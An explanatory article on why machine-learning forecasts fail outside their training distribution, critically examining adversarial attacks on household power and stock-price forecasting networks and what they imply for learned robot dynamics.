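# Why machine-learning predictions become unreliable outside their training data: stock prices, power consumption and safety-critical control

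## What does it mean for a prediction to be out of distribution?

A machine-learning model is a formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters. A computer adjusts the parameters until the formula's output comes close to the outcomes in a set of recorded examples. Electricity companies use such models to forecast demand, investors use them to forecast prices, and roboticists use them to predict how a machine will move when its motors turn. In each case, the evidence that the model works comes from data collected before the model went into use. Past accuracy is a good guide only if the new inputs resemble the old ones. If they don't, the error can be large without anything in the output to show it.

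### Forecasting one household's electricity

Supervised learning fits a model to pairs of inputs and correct outcomes. In forecasting, the input is a window of past values and the outcome is the value that came next. For example, *Adversarial Examples in Deep Learning for Multivariate Time Series Regression* (Mode and Hoque, 2020) uses the meter readings of a single household from December 2006 to November 2010. Mode and Hoque condensed one-minute readings into hourly ones and gave their models the last 14 hours of seven quantities, including voltage, current and active power (roughly, the power that does useful work in the appliances). The models predicted the active power in the following hour, so each input is a list of 98 numbers and each outcome is one number. Moving the window forward by an hour gives another pair, and three years of readings give about 26,000 pairs.

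Write $x_i$ for a window, $y_i$ for the power that the meter then recorded, and $f(x_i)$ for the forecast. Fitting means choosing the parameters of $f$ so as to make the mean squared error (MSE) small:

$$\text{MSE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(f(x_i)-y_i\big)^2$$

The root mean squared error (RMSE) is the square root of the MSE, so it is measured in kilowatts. Suppose a forecast is off by 0.2 kW in nine hours and by 2 kW in the tenth. The MSE is 0.436 and the RMSE is about 0.66 kW, although none of the ten hours had an error of that size. Both measures average over examples, so a model with a low RMSE can still be badly wrong on inputs that the examples rarely or never included.

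### The training distribution

A flexible model can more or less memorise its training examples, so practitioners judge it on data left out of the fitting. Mode and Hoque fitted their household models to the first three years and tested them on the last.

The usual account of what a good test score establishes assumes that the training examples come from a probability distribution, called the training distribution, $P$. Here, $P$ assigns a probability to each possible pair of a 14-hour window from this household, living as it did in those years, and the power it used in the next hour. Under $P$, quiet nights are common, an oven running at four in the morning is rare, and 500 volts at the socket is next to impossible.

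If the held-out examples also come from $P$, their average error estimates the expected error under $P$, and the estimate improves as the number of examples grows. The expected error can differ under another distribution $Q$, because $Q$ makes different inputs common or pairs the same inputs with different outcomes. The test does not measure the error under $Q$. For example, changing the model's outputs on every window that has probability zero under $P$ would not change the test score.

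Neighbouring windows of the household data share 13 of their 14 hours, so they are far from the independent draws that the textbook argument assumes. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Time Series* (Wu, Teng and colleagues, 2025) reviews theory that allows for such dependence, provided that it weakens as observations get further apart in time. The resulting limits on future error include a term for the difference between the past and future distributions. Nobody can measure that difference in advance, and a test on the last year of data shows only how the model did in that year.

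An input is out of distribution if it is improbable or impossible under the training distribution. A distribution shift is a difference between the training distribution and the one the model meets in use. However, Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022) note in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* that the field has no agreed precise definition of out-of-distribution data. Farquhar and Gal (2022) warn in *What 'Out-of-Distribution' Is and Is Not* that this ambiguity lets people mistake progress in limited cases for general progress. The two terms are worth keeping apart because an improbable input and a shift can each occur without the other. Sinha and colleagues point out that even without a shift, a model may do badly on rare inputs that its finite training sample hardly covered. A shift can also ruin forecasts on ordinary inputs, as happened in France in 2020.

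### Attacks, faulty readings and changes in the world

If the household forecasts suddenly get worse, someone may have tampered with the input. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, computed to make the model's error as large as possible. The attacker looks for the change $\delta$ that maximises $(f(x+\delta)-y)^2$ without moving any input value by more than a limit ε, called the perturbation budget. The family's habits haven't changed and the meter works, but the numbers that reach the model are wrong, and the attacker has chosen the errors to exploit this particular model's weaknesses.

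An input can also be out of distribution because the data are faulty, without anyone having chosen it. Berthelier, Nabil and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Reversible Instance Normalization*, describe data sets in which missing readings appear as zeros, sometimes for so long that whole windows are constant. Many forecasting models first divide each window by its own standard deviation, which is almost zero for a constant window, so the resulting values become enormous. No model could predict the sudden return from zeros to real readings, either. The researchers deleted such windows and dropped several electricity customers altogether. A fault like this can be far larger than any change an attacker is allowed to make, since a zero may replace a true reading of several kilowatts.

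The remaining possibility is that every reading is accurate and the world has changed. The joint distribution of inputs and outcomes can be written as $P(x,y) = P(x)\,P(y \mid x)$, where $P(x)$ is how often each input occurs and $P(y \mid x)$ is how likely each outcome is for a given input. Statisticians call a change in $P(x)$ alone covariate shift, and a change in $P(y \mid x)$ concept shift or concept drift.

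Cold weather in Alberta is an example of changed inputs. *Globalization for Scalable Short-term Load Forecasting* (2025), which covers hourly demand in 42 areas of the province, reports new winter peaks in two of them after extremely low temperatures and low wind generation. If people turn up their heating in response to cold just as they always did, the relation between weather and demand is unchanged, but the model has no training examples from weather this cold. Its forecast then depends on the type of model. A linear regression extends its straight line beyond the data. Models built from decision trees cannot forecast a load outside the range in their training data, so their forecasts for a record peak will be too low.

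In March 2020 the relation between the inputs and electricity demand itself changed. *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France* (Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude, 2020) describes how the weekday demand curve came to resemble a Saturday's. A mild Tuesday in March was still an ordinary input, but the demand that day was different. The average forecast error rose from about 1% to about 5% in the first weeks. The relation can also change slowly. Every new rooftop solar panel lowers demand on the grid at a given hour and amount of sunshine.

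The two cases need different remedies. When only the inputs change, a model that had captured $P(y \mid x)$ everywhere would still be right, so the error comes from poor extrapolation. When the relation changes, even a perfect model of the old relation is wrong, and correcting it requires new data. For this reason, *A Benchmark for Electrical Load Forecasting Across Grid Levels* (2026) trains new models every month to pick up newly installed appliances and changed habits.

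An experiment by Berthelier and colleagues shows how much forecasting error can come from a shift in the inputs alone. They trained models on one group of electricity customers and tested them on other customers at later dates. With a single rescaling for the whole data set, the MSE for 24-hour forecasts was 23.55. It fell to 0.93 when they rescaled each window by its own mean and standard deviation, which removes differences in level and scale between customers and periods. On road-traffic data, where the inputs had shifted little, the same method raised the MSE slightly, from 6.51 to 7.30. Rescaling also doesn't help when similar windows lead to different outcomes, which they found within the record of a single electricity customer.

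Whether an event changes the inputs or the relation between inputs and output depends on which inputs the modeller chose. For a model that uses only calendar and weather data, a lockdown changes the relation. If the model also has an input that marks lockdown days, the same event becomes an input value that no training example contained. *Globalization for Scalable Short-term Load Forecasting* includes such a marker for the pandemic. Most real events change both the inputs and the relation. The French models used the previous day's demand as an input, so within a day of the lockdown their inputs had shifted too.

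### Small changes and improbable inputs

A change is small if the altered input is close to the original, but whether that input is out of distribution depends on how probable it is under the training distribution. Replacing a window from a July night with one from a January evening is a large change, though both windows are ordinary. Raising one voltage reading by a tenth of a volt is a tiny change, and the new window is probably about as ordinary as the old one. But a small change can also produce an improbable window. Power is roughly voltage times current, so a perturbation that slightly raises the current and lowers the power in the same hour may give a combination that a working meter would hardly ever record, even though each number looks normal.

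*The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) shows that a neural network can fail on small perturbations that are fully in distribution. The experiment used an artificial problem in which every probability was known exactly. The data were points on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3, and the network had to tell which sphere a point lay on. All points on a given sphere were equally probable. After training on 50 million points, the network made no mistakes on 20 million new ones. The researchers then searched for mistakes near randomly chosen points, keeping the search on the sphere so that every altered point was exactly as probable as its starting point. On the inner sphere they found errors at an average distance of 0.18, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25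 apart.

*When adversarial examples are excusable* (2022) reached a different answer with other data. The researchers controlled the process that generated their images, so they could tell which images it was able to produce. An attack that was very hard to spot by eye cut the classifier's accuracy from 98.75% to 12.86%, and nearly all the images that fooled the classifier were ones the process could not have generated. Whether an adversarial input is out of distribution therefore has to be checked case by case. Mode and Hoque limited the size of their perturbations but did not estimate how probable the perturbed windows were, so their experiment does not show whether those windows were out of distribution.

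### The 2020 claim about learned dynamics

That matters because *Planning with Learned Dynamics* (Knuth, Chou and colleagues, 2020), by four roboticists at the University of Michigan, uses the experiment to explain why learned dynamics models need safeguards. The paper proposes a way to plan a robot's movements with such a model, which is fitted to data and predicts a system's next state from its present state and the control applied. For a drone, the state might be its position and tilt. The introduction says that machine-learning methods often lack formal guarantees, and cites forecasts of stock prices and power consumption, where small perturbations from the training data lead to "drastically poor and costly predictions". It concludes that even small perturbations from the training distribution can give untrustworthy results, so using AI systems to predict dynamics can lead to "unsafe,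 unpredictable behavior".

Spelled out, the argument has four steps:

1. Small perturbations made forecasts of stock prices and power consumption much worse.
2. Small departures from the training distribution can do the same, whatever their cause.
3. Learned dynamics models are open to such errors just as forecasting models are.
4. A machine that acts on a badly wrong prediction of its next state may do something dangerous.

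The only work Knuth and colleagues cite for these claims is a study by Mode and Hoque, which bears directly only on the forecasts. They trained their models on clean data, then attacked them with perturbations computed to increase the error, which raised the RMSE by between 11% and 35%. They did not test a broken meter, a change in the household's habits or in the market, or a machine that acted on a forecast.

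The step from attacks to departures in general is the weakest part of the argument, and it is easy to miss because it is made by changing "training data" to "the training distribution". An attacker searches through possible small changes for one that does great harm, while frost, wear or a loose cable changes the input in a direction nobody chose. An attack therefore indicates how bad a change of a given size can be, but not how often an unchosen change of that size does comparable damage. An attack can also understate the damage, since real changes have no size limit. The French lockdown, for example, multiplied forecast errors by about five.

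The extension to learned dynamics is easier to accept, because a dynamics model, like a forecasting model, takes measured values and returns the next ones. It can also go wrong without an adversary. Sinha and colleagues give the example of a delivery drone whose actuators slowly degrade until the learned predictions are dangerously inaccurate. That example is only an illustration, but in experiments by Knuth and colleagues, simulated robots often strayed far from plans made without regard to the training data.

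The conclusion is only that learned models "can" lead to unsafe behaviour, and one good example is enough to show that. But an engineer deciding whether to let a drone fly over a street needs to know how often its predictions fail and how far from the training data it has to go before they do, and can't learn either from an attack on two sets of forecasts.

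## What happened to the stock-price and power-consumption forecasts?

Mode and Hoque, of the University of Missouri, tested whether attacks designed for image classifiers also work on forecasting models. Researchers already knew that changes too slight to see could make an image classifier assign a picture to the wrong category. Ismail Fawaz, Forestier and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks for Time Series Classification*, had applied the attacks to models that classify time series. In one example, a slight change to the spectrum of a coffee sample made a network label Robusta beans as the more valuable Arabica. Mode and Hoque used that study's definitions and algorithms almost unchanged on models that predict a quantity instead of a category.

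A classifier's answer is right or wrong, so an attack on it either succeeds or fails. Mode and Hoque likewise required the perturbed input to give a different output from the original. But nearly any change to a forecasting model's input shifts its output a little, so whether an attack has succeeded depends on how far the forecast moved and how far it would have to move to harm anyone.

### The data and the networks

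The first data set was the French household's meter record, in 14-hour windows. Its seven inputs were active power, reactive power, voltage, current and readings from three sub-meters in different parts of the house. The second data set held five years of daily records for Google shares. The models forecast the next day's opening price from the average price and trading volume on the previous 60 days. Mode and Hoque trained the models on the earliest 70% of the share data and tested them on the latest 30%, roughly the last year and a half.

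They trained three types of neural network on each data set. A convolutional neural network (CNN) slides small filters along the window, and each filter responds to a short pattern, such as a sudden rise, wherever it occurs. A long short-term memory network (LSTM) processes the window one time step at a time and updates an internal memory, using adjustable "gates" to control how much of the old memory remains. A gated recurrent unit network (GRU) works similarly but has fewer gates. All the networks had three hidden layers. On clean data, the LSTM forecast the household's power consumption best and the GRU forecast the share price best.

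### How the attacks compute a harmful change

Both attacks use the gradient of the error, a list with one number for each input value. Each number is how fast the error grows when that value rises slightly and the others stay fixed. Training also uses gradients, but to adjust the model's parameters, whereas an attacker keeps the parameters fixed and adjusts the input.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. It computes the whole perturbation $\eta$ in one step:

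$$\eta = \epsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x,y)\big), \qquad x' = x + \eta$$

Here $J$ is the squared error of the forecast, $\nabla_x J$ is its gradient with respect to the input $x$, and $y$ is the true outcome. The sign function replaces each positive number in the gradient with +1 and each negative number with −1. Every input value therefore moves by the full perturbation budget ε in the direction that increases the error, even if that value hardly affects the forecast.

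For the squared error, the gradient works out as

$$\nabla_x J = 2\,\big(f(x)-y\big)\,\nabla_x f(x)$$

The factor $f(x)-y$ is positive if the forecast is too high and negative if it is too low. So the attack makes a forecast that is too high even higher, and one that is too low even lower.

*Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) introduced the basic iterative method (BIM) for images. BIM takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each. If a step moves an input value more than ε from its original, the method moves it back to the limit. Mode and Hoque set ε to 0.2 for both attacks and gave BIM 200 steps of 0.001. These steps add up to exactly 0.2, so a value reaches the limit only if all 200 move it in the same direction. If the gradient changes sign along the way, the value ends up closer to its original. This explains why the series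 perturbed with BIM look more like the originals in Mode and Hoque's plots.

Each step of BIM should start from the result of the previous one, as in the formula of Kurakin and colleagues, but in Mode and Hoque's printed algorithm each step adds its 0.001 to the original input. If the method were run that way, it would never move any value by more than 0.001, however many steps it took. Perturbations 200 times smaller than those of FGSM would then have done more damage, a far more alarming result than the one they claim.

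A misprint is more likely. Mode and Hoque (2020) print the update correctly in a companion paper from the same month, *Crafting Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning Based Prognostics*. Ismail Fawaz and colleagues, who ran their attacks with a public library called CleverHans, also print it correctly. Mode and Hoque's released code contains CleverHans functions too, according to kandi's *adversarial-MTSR* page, which automatically lists the code's contents.

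### How much the errors grew

The attacks raised the RMSE of every network on both data sets:

| Network attacked | Power, FGSM | Power, BIM | Stock, FGSM | Stock, BIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 19.9% | 25.9% | 16.0% | 35.2% |
| LSTM | 12.3% | 22.9% | 12.9% | 27.2% |
| GRU | 11.0% | 21.7% | 13.1% | 28.9% |

The attacks harmed the CNN most in every column, and BIM always did more harm than FGSM. That second result is reassuring about the experiment, because Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) warn in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defences against such attacks, that an iterative attack that does less damage than a single-step one often contains a mistake. They also advise doubling the number of steps to see whether the attack gets stronger. The 200 steps used here were just enough to reach the limit, so a longer search might well have found worse perturbations,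 and the BIM figures are best read as minimum estimates of the worst case within that limit.

An attacker who cannot inspect a model may still be able to train a similar one, compute perturbations for it, and use them on the original. Mode and Hoque tested this by giving each network inputs they had perturbed to mislead another. The RMSE rose by 6.6% to 24.1%. Perturbations computed for the CNN transferred best. On the share data, the BIM versions raised the LSTM's error by 24.1% and the GRU's by 23.4%. An attacker can therefore do much of the damage without knowing the model's exact parameters. However, all three networks had learned from the same records, and a real attacker would need access to those or similar ones.

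On the share data, FGSM perturbations computed for the CNN raised the errors of the LSTM and the GRU by 16.9% and 16.2% when transferred to them. Oddly, perturbations computed for the LSTM and the GRU themselves raised their errors by only 12.9% and 13.1%. An attacker with full access to either network could also use the CNN's perturbations, so the direct attacks missed stronger perturbations that were available. FGSM was evidently a weak attack on these two networks, and Carlini and colleagues say that nobody should rely on it alone, since its inventors never meant it as a strong test.

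Mode and Hoque also varied the budget, ε, for the best network on each data set. The error kept growing with ε under BIM, but larger values added little under FGSM, probably because of the same weakness. A gradient describes how the error changes close to the original input, so it can be a poor guide to the effect of larger changes. Kurakin and colleagues had seen something similar with images, where accuracy under the one-step attack stayed roughly level until ε reached 32 on a brightness scale of 0 to 255. The worst possible perturbation within a larger budget is always at least as harmful, because an attacker can leave part of the budget unused. The flat curve is therefore a limitation of FGSM and gives no reason to think that the networks would cope with larger changes. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting*, a 2024 paper that used the same household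 records, reports that the error under FGSM did grow with ε.

### Were the errors drastic?

Knuth and colleagues cite these results as evidence of "drastically poor" predictions, but the averages don't fit that description very well. For example, if the CNN's forecasts of the household's power had started with an RMSE of 0.50 kW, BIM would have raised it to 0.63 kW, which for most purposes would be only a nuisance.

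However, the RMSE would also be 0.63 kW if 99 out of 100 forecasts still missed by 0.50 kW and the other missed by 3.9 kW. The percentages in the table can't rule that out.

Mode and Hoque describe some large changes in single forecasts. For the 161st hour, the CNN's forecast was 2.10 kW on clean data, 1.36 kW under FGSM and 0.37 kW under BIM. For the 219th hour, it was 4.51 kW on clean data, 5.24 kW under FGSM and 6.94 kW under BIM. The drop from 2.10 to 0.37 kW is 82%, which is fair to call "drastic". But these are two hours picked from a year-long test period, so they show that large changes occurred but not how often. The 82% is also relative to the clean forecast, not to the power the household actually used. If the household used 2.5 kW, for example, the error grew from 0.4 kW to about 2.1 kW.

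Mode and Hoque print the individual share-price forecasts with a dollar sign, but the values are on a normalised scale, so they are not actual prices. For day 11 of the test, the CNN's forecast rose from 0.781 to 0.864 under FGSM and to 0.975 under BIM, which they report as increases of 10.6% and 24.8%. For day 297, it fell from 0.662 to 0.607 under FGSM and to 0.556 under BIM, decreases of 8.3% and 16%.

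Normalising usually means subtracting the lowest price in the data and dividing by the range, so a percentage change in the normalised price differs from the percentage change in the actual price. For example, if 0 stands for $500 and 1 for $1,500, a rise from 0.781 to 0.975 is a rise from $1,281 to $1,475, or about 15%. On the same scale, the fall on day 297 is about 9% rather than 16%. This does not affect the percentages in the table, because converting back to dollars multiplies the RMSE before and after the attack by the same factor.

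"Drastic" would better describe the results in Mode and Hoque's companion paper, where they attacked networks that use simulated NASA sensor data to estimate how long an aircraft engine will last before it fails. With ε = 0.3, FGSM raised the RMSE by 194% to 234% and BIM by 394% to 451%. The LSTM and the GRU read 80 time steps from 14 sensors and the CNN read 100, so an attacker could alter over 1,000 values, compared with fewer than 100 in the household power forecasts. That may explain part of the difference, since Ismail Fawaz and colleagues found that networks trained on short series were harder to mislead.

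But the length of the series can't be the whole explanation. In the 2024 attack on the household data, FGSM raised an LSTM's error by 128% at ε = 0.1, ten times the rise that Mode and Hoque found for their LSTM with an ε twice as large. A percentage rise depends on the model's initial accuracy, the scaling of the data and the details of training. The figure of 11% to 35% comes from one set of networks and shouldn't be treated as a general measure of how fragile or robust forecasts are.

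### Were the perturbations small?

Knuth and colleagues also describe the perturbations as small. Mode and Hoque don't state the unit of ε, but they plot the perturbed inputs as normalised values, and in the engine study they normalised the data before the attack. If the scale runs from 0 for the lowest value to 1 for the highest, as the price forecasts suggest, then ε = 0.2 lets an attacker move every input value by a fifth of its range.

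On the illustrative dollar scale, the change is $200 in each of the past 60 days' prices. For a household whose power use varies between 0 and 6 kW, it is 1.2 kW in every hour. Someone looking at a single altered meter reading might not notice, since an oven can add that much, but a trader would notice a share price that was wrong by $200.

In the best-known image example by Goodfellow and colleagues, ε was 0.007, which matches the smallest difference in brightness that an ordinary image file can record. They used 0.25 on handwritten digits, which people can still read. But according to Carlini and colleagues, noise of 0.2 makes most small colour photographs completely unrecognisable. Whether 0.2 is small therefore depends on how much the quantity normally varies and on what a person or a checking program would notice. Mode and Hoque tested neither for their two data sets.

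### Two missing comparisons

Mode and Hoque did not compare their networks with a forecast that repeats the last observed value. Forecasters often use this rule as a minimum standard, because a complicated model that can't beat it is of little use. The comparison would also have shown whether the attack exploited something peculiar to neural networks.

If an attacker can raise yesterday's price by 0.2 on the normalised scale, a rule that forecasts today's price as equal to yesterday's will also forecast 0.2 too high. The CNN's forecast on day 11 rose by 0.194 under BIM. If its inputs and output share a scale, the network was slightly less sensitive in this chosen example than the rule, which has no adjustable parameters. If the price typically changes by $20 a day, the rule normally misses by 0.02, and the attack could raise its error to 0.22, or eleven times as much. Any method that uses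 recent data goes wrong when somebody falsifies that data, whether or not it involves machine learning.

The household example is less favourable to the network. The forecast for the 161st hour fell by 1.73 kW, which is more than a fifth of this home's hourly power range if that range is around 6 kW, so the CNN seems to have amplified the change in its inputs. The comparison is uncertain, though, because Mode and Hoque list seven inputs but describe perturbing reactive power and "the remaining five", without saying whether the seventh was left unchanged. If the seventh was active power itself, the last-value rule's forecast would not have changed.

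Mode and Hoque also didn't test random noise for comparison, so nobody can tell how much of the damage came from choosing the direction carefully and how much would have come from moving every input by 0.2 in any direction. The check would have been easy, and Carlini and colleagues had recommended it the year before. Mode and Hoque had studied random sensor noise in earlier work on engines.

Wind-power forecasts suggest what the comparison might have shown. In *Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Wind Power Forecasts* (2023), an attack closely related to BIM, with ε = 0.15, raised an LSTM's RMSE from 12.90% to 15.30% of the wind farms' capacity, while noise raised it only to 13.01%. If the household and share-price networks behaved similarly, nearly all of the added error came from the chosen direction of the perturbation, and ordinary random meter errors would have done the forecasts little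 harm. That would weaken the case for applying the result to departures from the training data that nobody chose.

### What the attacker would have to know and do

FGSM needs the true outcome $y$ to determine whether a forecast is too high or too low. Researchers can look it up because they attack forecasts of a past year, but someone attacking a live forecast can't. *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models for Time Series Forecasting* (2024) makes this point and replaces the outcome with the model's own forecast. That substitution doesn't work for FGSM with a squared error, because $f(x)-y$ becomes zero, so the gradient is zero and the input doesn't change.

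A live attacker, who does not know the outcomes, could still push every forecast in one direction, but this may raise the error much less. Suppose that every forecast misses by 0.5 kW, half of them too high and half too low, and that the attack can move any forecast by 0.1 kW. An attacker who knows the outcomes can increase every miss to 0.6 kW, which raises the RMSE by 20%. An attacker who pushes every forecast down increases half of the misses to 0.6 kW but reduces the other half to 0.4 kW, so the RMSE rises by only 2%. Real errors vary in size, and an attacker may want forecasts that are too low even if some of them become more accurate. Still, a large part of the rises in the table could come from using the outcomes to choose which way to push each forecast.

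Another difficulty is that the windows overlap. A 3 p.m. meter reading is an input to each of the next 14 forecasts, and a day's share price is an input to 60. The attack alters each window separately, so it may raise the 3 p.m. reading for one forecast and lower it for the next. An attacker who tampered with the meter could give each reading only one false value. To carry out the attack as Mode and Hoque describe it, someone would have to intercept and alter each window between the stored data and the model. Kirman Tokgoz, Gungor and colleagues (2026), who later attacked the same household's data in *INTARG*, call it unrealistic to assume that an attacker perturbs every data point. They attacked only at selected times and still raised the error at those times by a factor of up to 2.17, so limits on the attacker do not make forecasts safe.

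None of this makes the experiment invalid as a stress test, where it makes sense to give the attacker every advantage.

### Power cuts and trading losses

Mode and Hoque write that false data in a load-forecasting system could lead to "a nationwide power outage", and that investors misled by a forecast could lose money. Both claims are extrapolations, since the experiment involved no power station or trading account. It also did not estimate the cost of any error, so it does not directly support the claim by Knuth and colleagues that the predictions were "costly".

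The largest change among the published household forecasts, from 4.51 to 6.94 kW, is about what an electric kettle draws. Grid operators plan for the combined demand of many homes and businesses, and errors for single homes partly cancel out. To threaten a national grid, an attacker would have to push a very large number of household forecasts in the same direction or attack the forecast of total demand. Even then, whether anyone lost power would depend partly on the operators' reserves and their ability to correct the forecast during the day.

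The RMSE doesn't show whether a trader using the stock-price forecasts would have lost money. For someone who buys when the forecast is above today's price and sells when it is below, what matters most is whether the forecast is above or below that price. A perturbation could move the forecast a long way without changing the trade, while a much smaller one could make the trader sell instead of buy.

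## Why can a small change in the input cause a large error?

A small change in the input can change a forecast a lot if it combines many slight alterations that push the forecast in the same direction, or if the model's output changes very steeply near that input. Either can happen even when the model scores well on past data. Those data also don't determine how the model behaves on combinations of inputs that they don't contain. Some of these combinations are close enough to ordinary inputs for a small change to reach them, while others, such as record cold, are much further away. A forecast can also be badly wrong on an ordinary, unaltered input if the world changes.

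### Many small changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues explained the effect with a linear model, which multiplies each input value by a weight and adds the results:

$$f(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n + b$$

If an attacker adds $\eta_i$ to each input value $x_i$, the output changes by the sum of the products $w_i\eta_i$. No $\eta_i$ may be larger than the perturbation budget ε, so each product is largest when $\eta_i$ has size ε and the same sign as $w_i$. The largest possible change is therefore

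$$\epsilon\,\big(|w_1| + |w_2| + \dots + |w_n|\big) = \epsilon\, m\, n$$

where $m$ is the average size of a weight.

Each household forecast has 98 inputs. If every weight has size 0.02 and ε is 0.2, each input can move the forecast by only 0.004, but all 98 together can move it by 0.39 on a scale from 0 to 1.

If the signs are random instead, most of the changes cancel, and the typical shift is $0.004 \times \sqrt{98}$, or about 0.04. Fewer than one in 100,000 random choices of signs produce at least half the largest shift. The gap widens with more inputs of the same weight, because the largest shift grows in proportion to $n$ and the typical random shift only in proportion to $\sqrt{n}$. This cancellation is a good explanation of why noise did so little harm to the wind-power forecasts.

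It also explains why training on noisy data is a poor defence. Goodfellow and colleagues trained an image classifier on handwritten digits with +ε or −ε added at random to each pixel. The classifier still misclassified 86.2% of images altered by FGSM, compared with 89.4% for a network trained without noise.

Input changes can share the same sign even when nobody chose them. A badly calibrated meter, for example, may raise all 14 hourly readings of one quantity. If each reading has a weight of +0.02, an error of 0.2 in each raises the forecast by 0.056. That is more than the typical shift when all 98 inputs change at random, although only a seventh of the inputs are wrong.

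The sum of the absolute weights matters more than the number of inputs. A plain average of 98 readings has weights that add up to 1, so changing each reading by up to 0.2 can move the average by only 0.2. A forecast that continues the latest trend uses just two readings, adding the last change to the last reading. It equals twice the last reading minus the one before, so its absolute weights add up to 3. An attacker who raises the last reading by 0.2 and lowers the previous one by 0.2 moves this forecast by 0.6.

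The trend forecast is sensitive because it relies on the difference between two nearly equal numbers. If successive readings usually differ by 0.05, a change of 0.2 is four times as large as the difference the forecast relies on. *Towards Explaining Adversarial Examples Phenomenon in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) reviews rival explanations of adversarial examples, including the similar view that models rely on features that do help to predict the outcome but that a small perturbation can overwrite.

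Goodfellow and colleagues argue that many neural networks, including the LSTM, are nearly linear because designers choose nearly linear components to make training easier. They also suggest that networks trained for the same task learn similar weights, which would explain why perturbations that Mode and Hoque computed for one network also caused errors in the others.

The linear explanation can't fully account for the household and share-price results. In a linear model the gradient has the same signs everywhere, so the 200 small steps of BIM would end exactly where the single step of FGSM does. But on the share data, BIM raised the CNN's error more than twice as much as FGSM did, so the network's response must have been considerably non-linear within the perturbation budget. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) also found that image classifiers were more non-linear in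 the FGSM direction than in random directions. According to the paper, this refutes the linear explanation.

The adding-up argument still holds for very small perturbations, because any smooth function is almost linear over a short enough distance. The gradient then takes the place of the weights. For larger perturbations, the network's curvature can make the error larger or smaller than the linear formula predicts.

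### Steepness and average error

The Lipschitz constant of a model is an upper limit on how much its output changes per unit of change in its input. It is the smallest number $L$ for which

$$|f(x) - f(x')| \le L\,\lVert x - x' \rVert$$

holds for every pair of inputs $x$ and $x'$. The value depends on how one measures the distance between inputs. If the distance is the largest change to any single input value, then $L$ for a linear model is the sum of its absolute weights: 1 for the average, 1.96 for the household example and 3 for the trend forecast. A perturbation within a budget ε can add at most $L\epsilon$ to the size of the error.

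A low average error puts no limit on $L$. Suppose a household model has an RMSE of 0.5 kW, and so an MSE of 0.25. A spike that raises its forecast by 3 kW on windows with a total probability of one in a million would raise the squared error there to about 12, but the MSE by only about 0.00001. A test on a year of hourly data has a 99% chance of missing the spike. The spike can be made narrower, and its sides steeper, without limit and with almost no effect on the test score.

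Training doesn't prevent such spikes. The sphere-sorting network that Gilmer and colleagues studied had a perfect test score but still misclassified points close to ordinary ones. Models built from decision trees have no finite Lipschitz constant, because their output jumps when an input crosses a threshold.

A model with a small $L$ can still be inaccurate. A model that forecasts 1 kW for every hour has an $L$ of zero but is useless. The real relation can also be steep. A thermostat may switch on a 3 kW heater when the temperature falls by half a degree, and a model too smooth to reproduce that jump will be wrong on one side of it or both.

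The model's Lipschitz constant, $L$, can help set a limit on its error at a new input. If the true relation also has a Lipschitz constant, and we ignore randomness in the outcomes, the error at a new input can exceed the error at a nearby training input by at most the distance between them times the sum of the two constants. Knuth and colleagues use a limit of this kind for learned dynamics models. When a model's outputs become its next inputs, an error can also grow by a factor of up to $L$ at each step.

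### Directions that the training data leave open

Many models can fit the same data equally well. In the household data, the voltage hardly varies, so power and electric current rise and fall together. Suppose that after normalisation the two readings never differ by more than 0.01. One model forecasts that the next hour's power will equal the last power reading. Another forecasts three times the last reading of electric current minus twice the last power reading. The two forecasts differ by at most 0.03 on every ordinary window, so no test on such data could show a large difference between them.

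If the current reading rises by 0.1 and the power reading falls by 0.1, the simpler model's forecast falls by 0.1, while the other model's rises by 0.5. The change is small compared with the range of either quantity, but it is 20 times the largest gap between the two readings in the training data. A small change can therefore take the input far outside the training data if it is in a direction in which the data hardly vary.

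*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it could return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. Which one it returns then depends on arbitrary details, such as the parameters' random starting values.

D'Amour and colleagues give an example using the standard model of an epidemic, in which each infected person infects others at a rate $\beta$ and stays infectious for $D$ days on average. Early in an outbreak, the number of infected people grows at the rate $\beta - 1/D$, so early case counts determine only that difference. The growth rate is 0.1 per day both when $\beta = 0.2$ per day and $D = 10$ and when $\beta = 1.1$ per day and $D = 1$. But about 15% of the population are infected at the peak in the first case and about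 0.4% in the second. They found fits to the same early data whose predicted peaks were orders of magnitude apart, even though the data came from exactly the kind of model they were fitting. Epidemiologists deal with this by using other evidence, such as how long patients remain infectious.

Neural networks usually have far more parameters than the data can determine. In a mathematical analysis of a simplified network, D'Amour and colleagues found that adding the same small shift to every input could triple one trained model's error while barely affecting another model with the same test error. Because the shift was chosen deliberately, this result helps to explain attacks. It also means that a perturbation may exploit a weakness that arose by chance in one training run.

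Larger changes can also cause errors, even when they are not chosen to fool the classifier. Researchers trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in their random starting point. On ordinary test images, all 50 had nearly the same accuracy, with a mean of 75.9% and a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, the mean fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. Accuracy on the ordinary images barely helped predict which classifiers would be most accurate on the pixelated ones.

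Simple models can have the same problem. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 versions of a linear model that predicts eye pressure from genes. They grouped genetic variants that people tend to inherit together, and each version used a different selection of one variant per group. All the versions did about equally well on British participants in a medical database, but their results varied much more on participants whom the study classed as "non-British". The rank correlation between the versions' scores on the two sets of participants was only 0.135.

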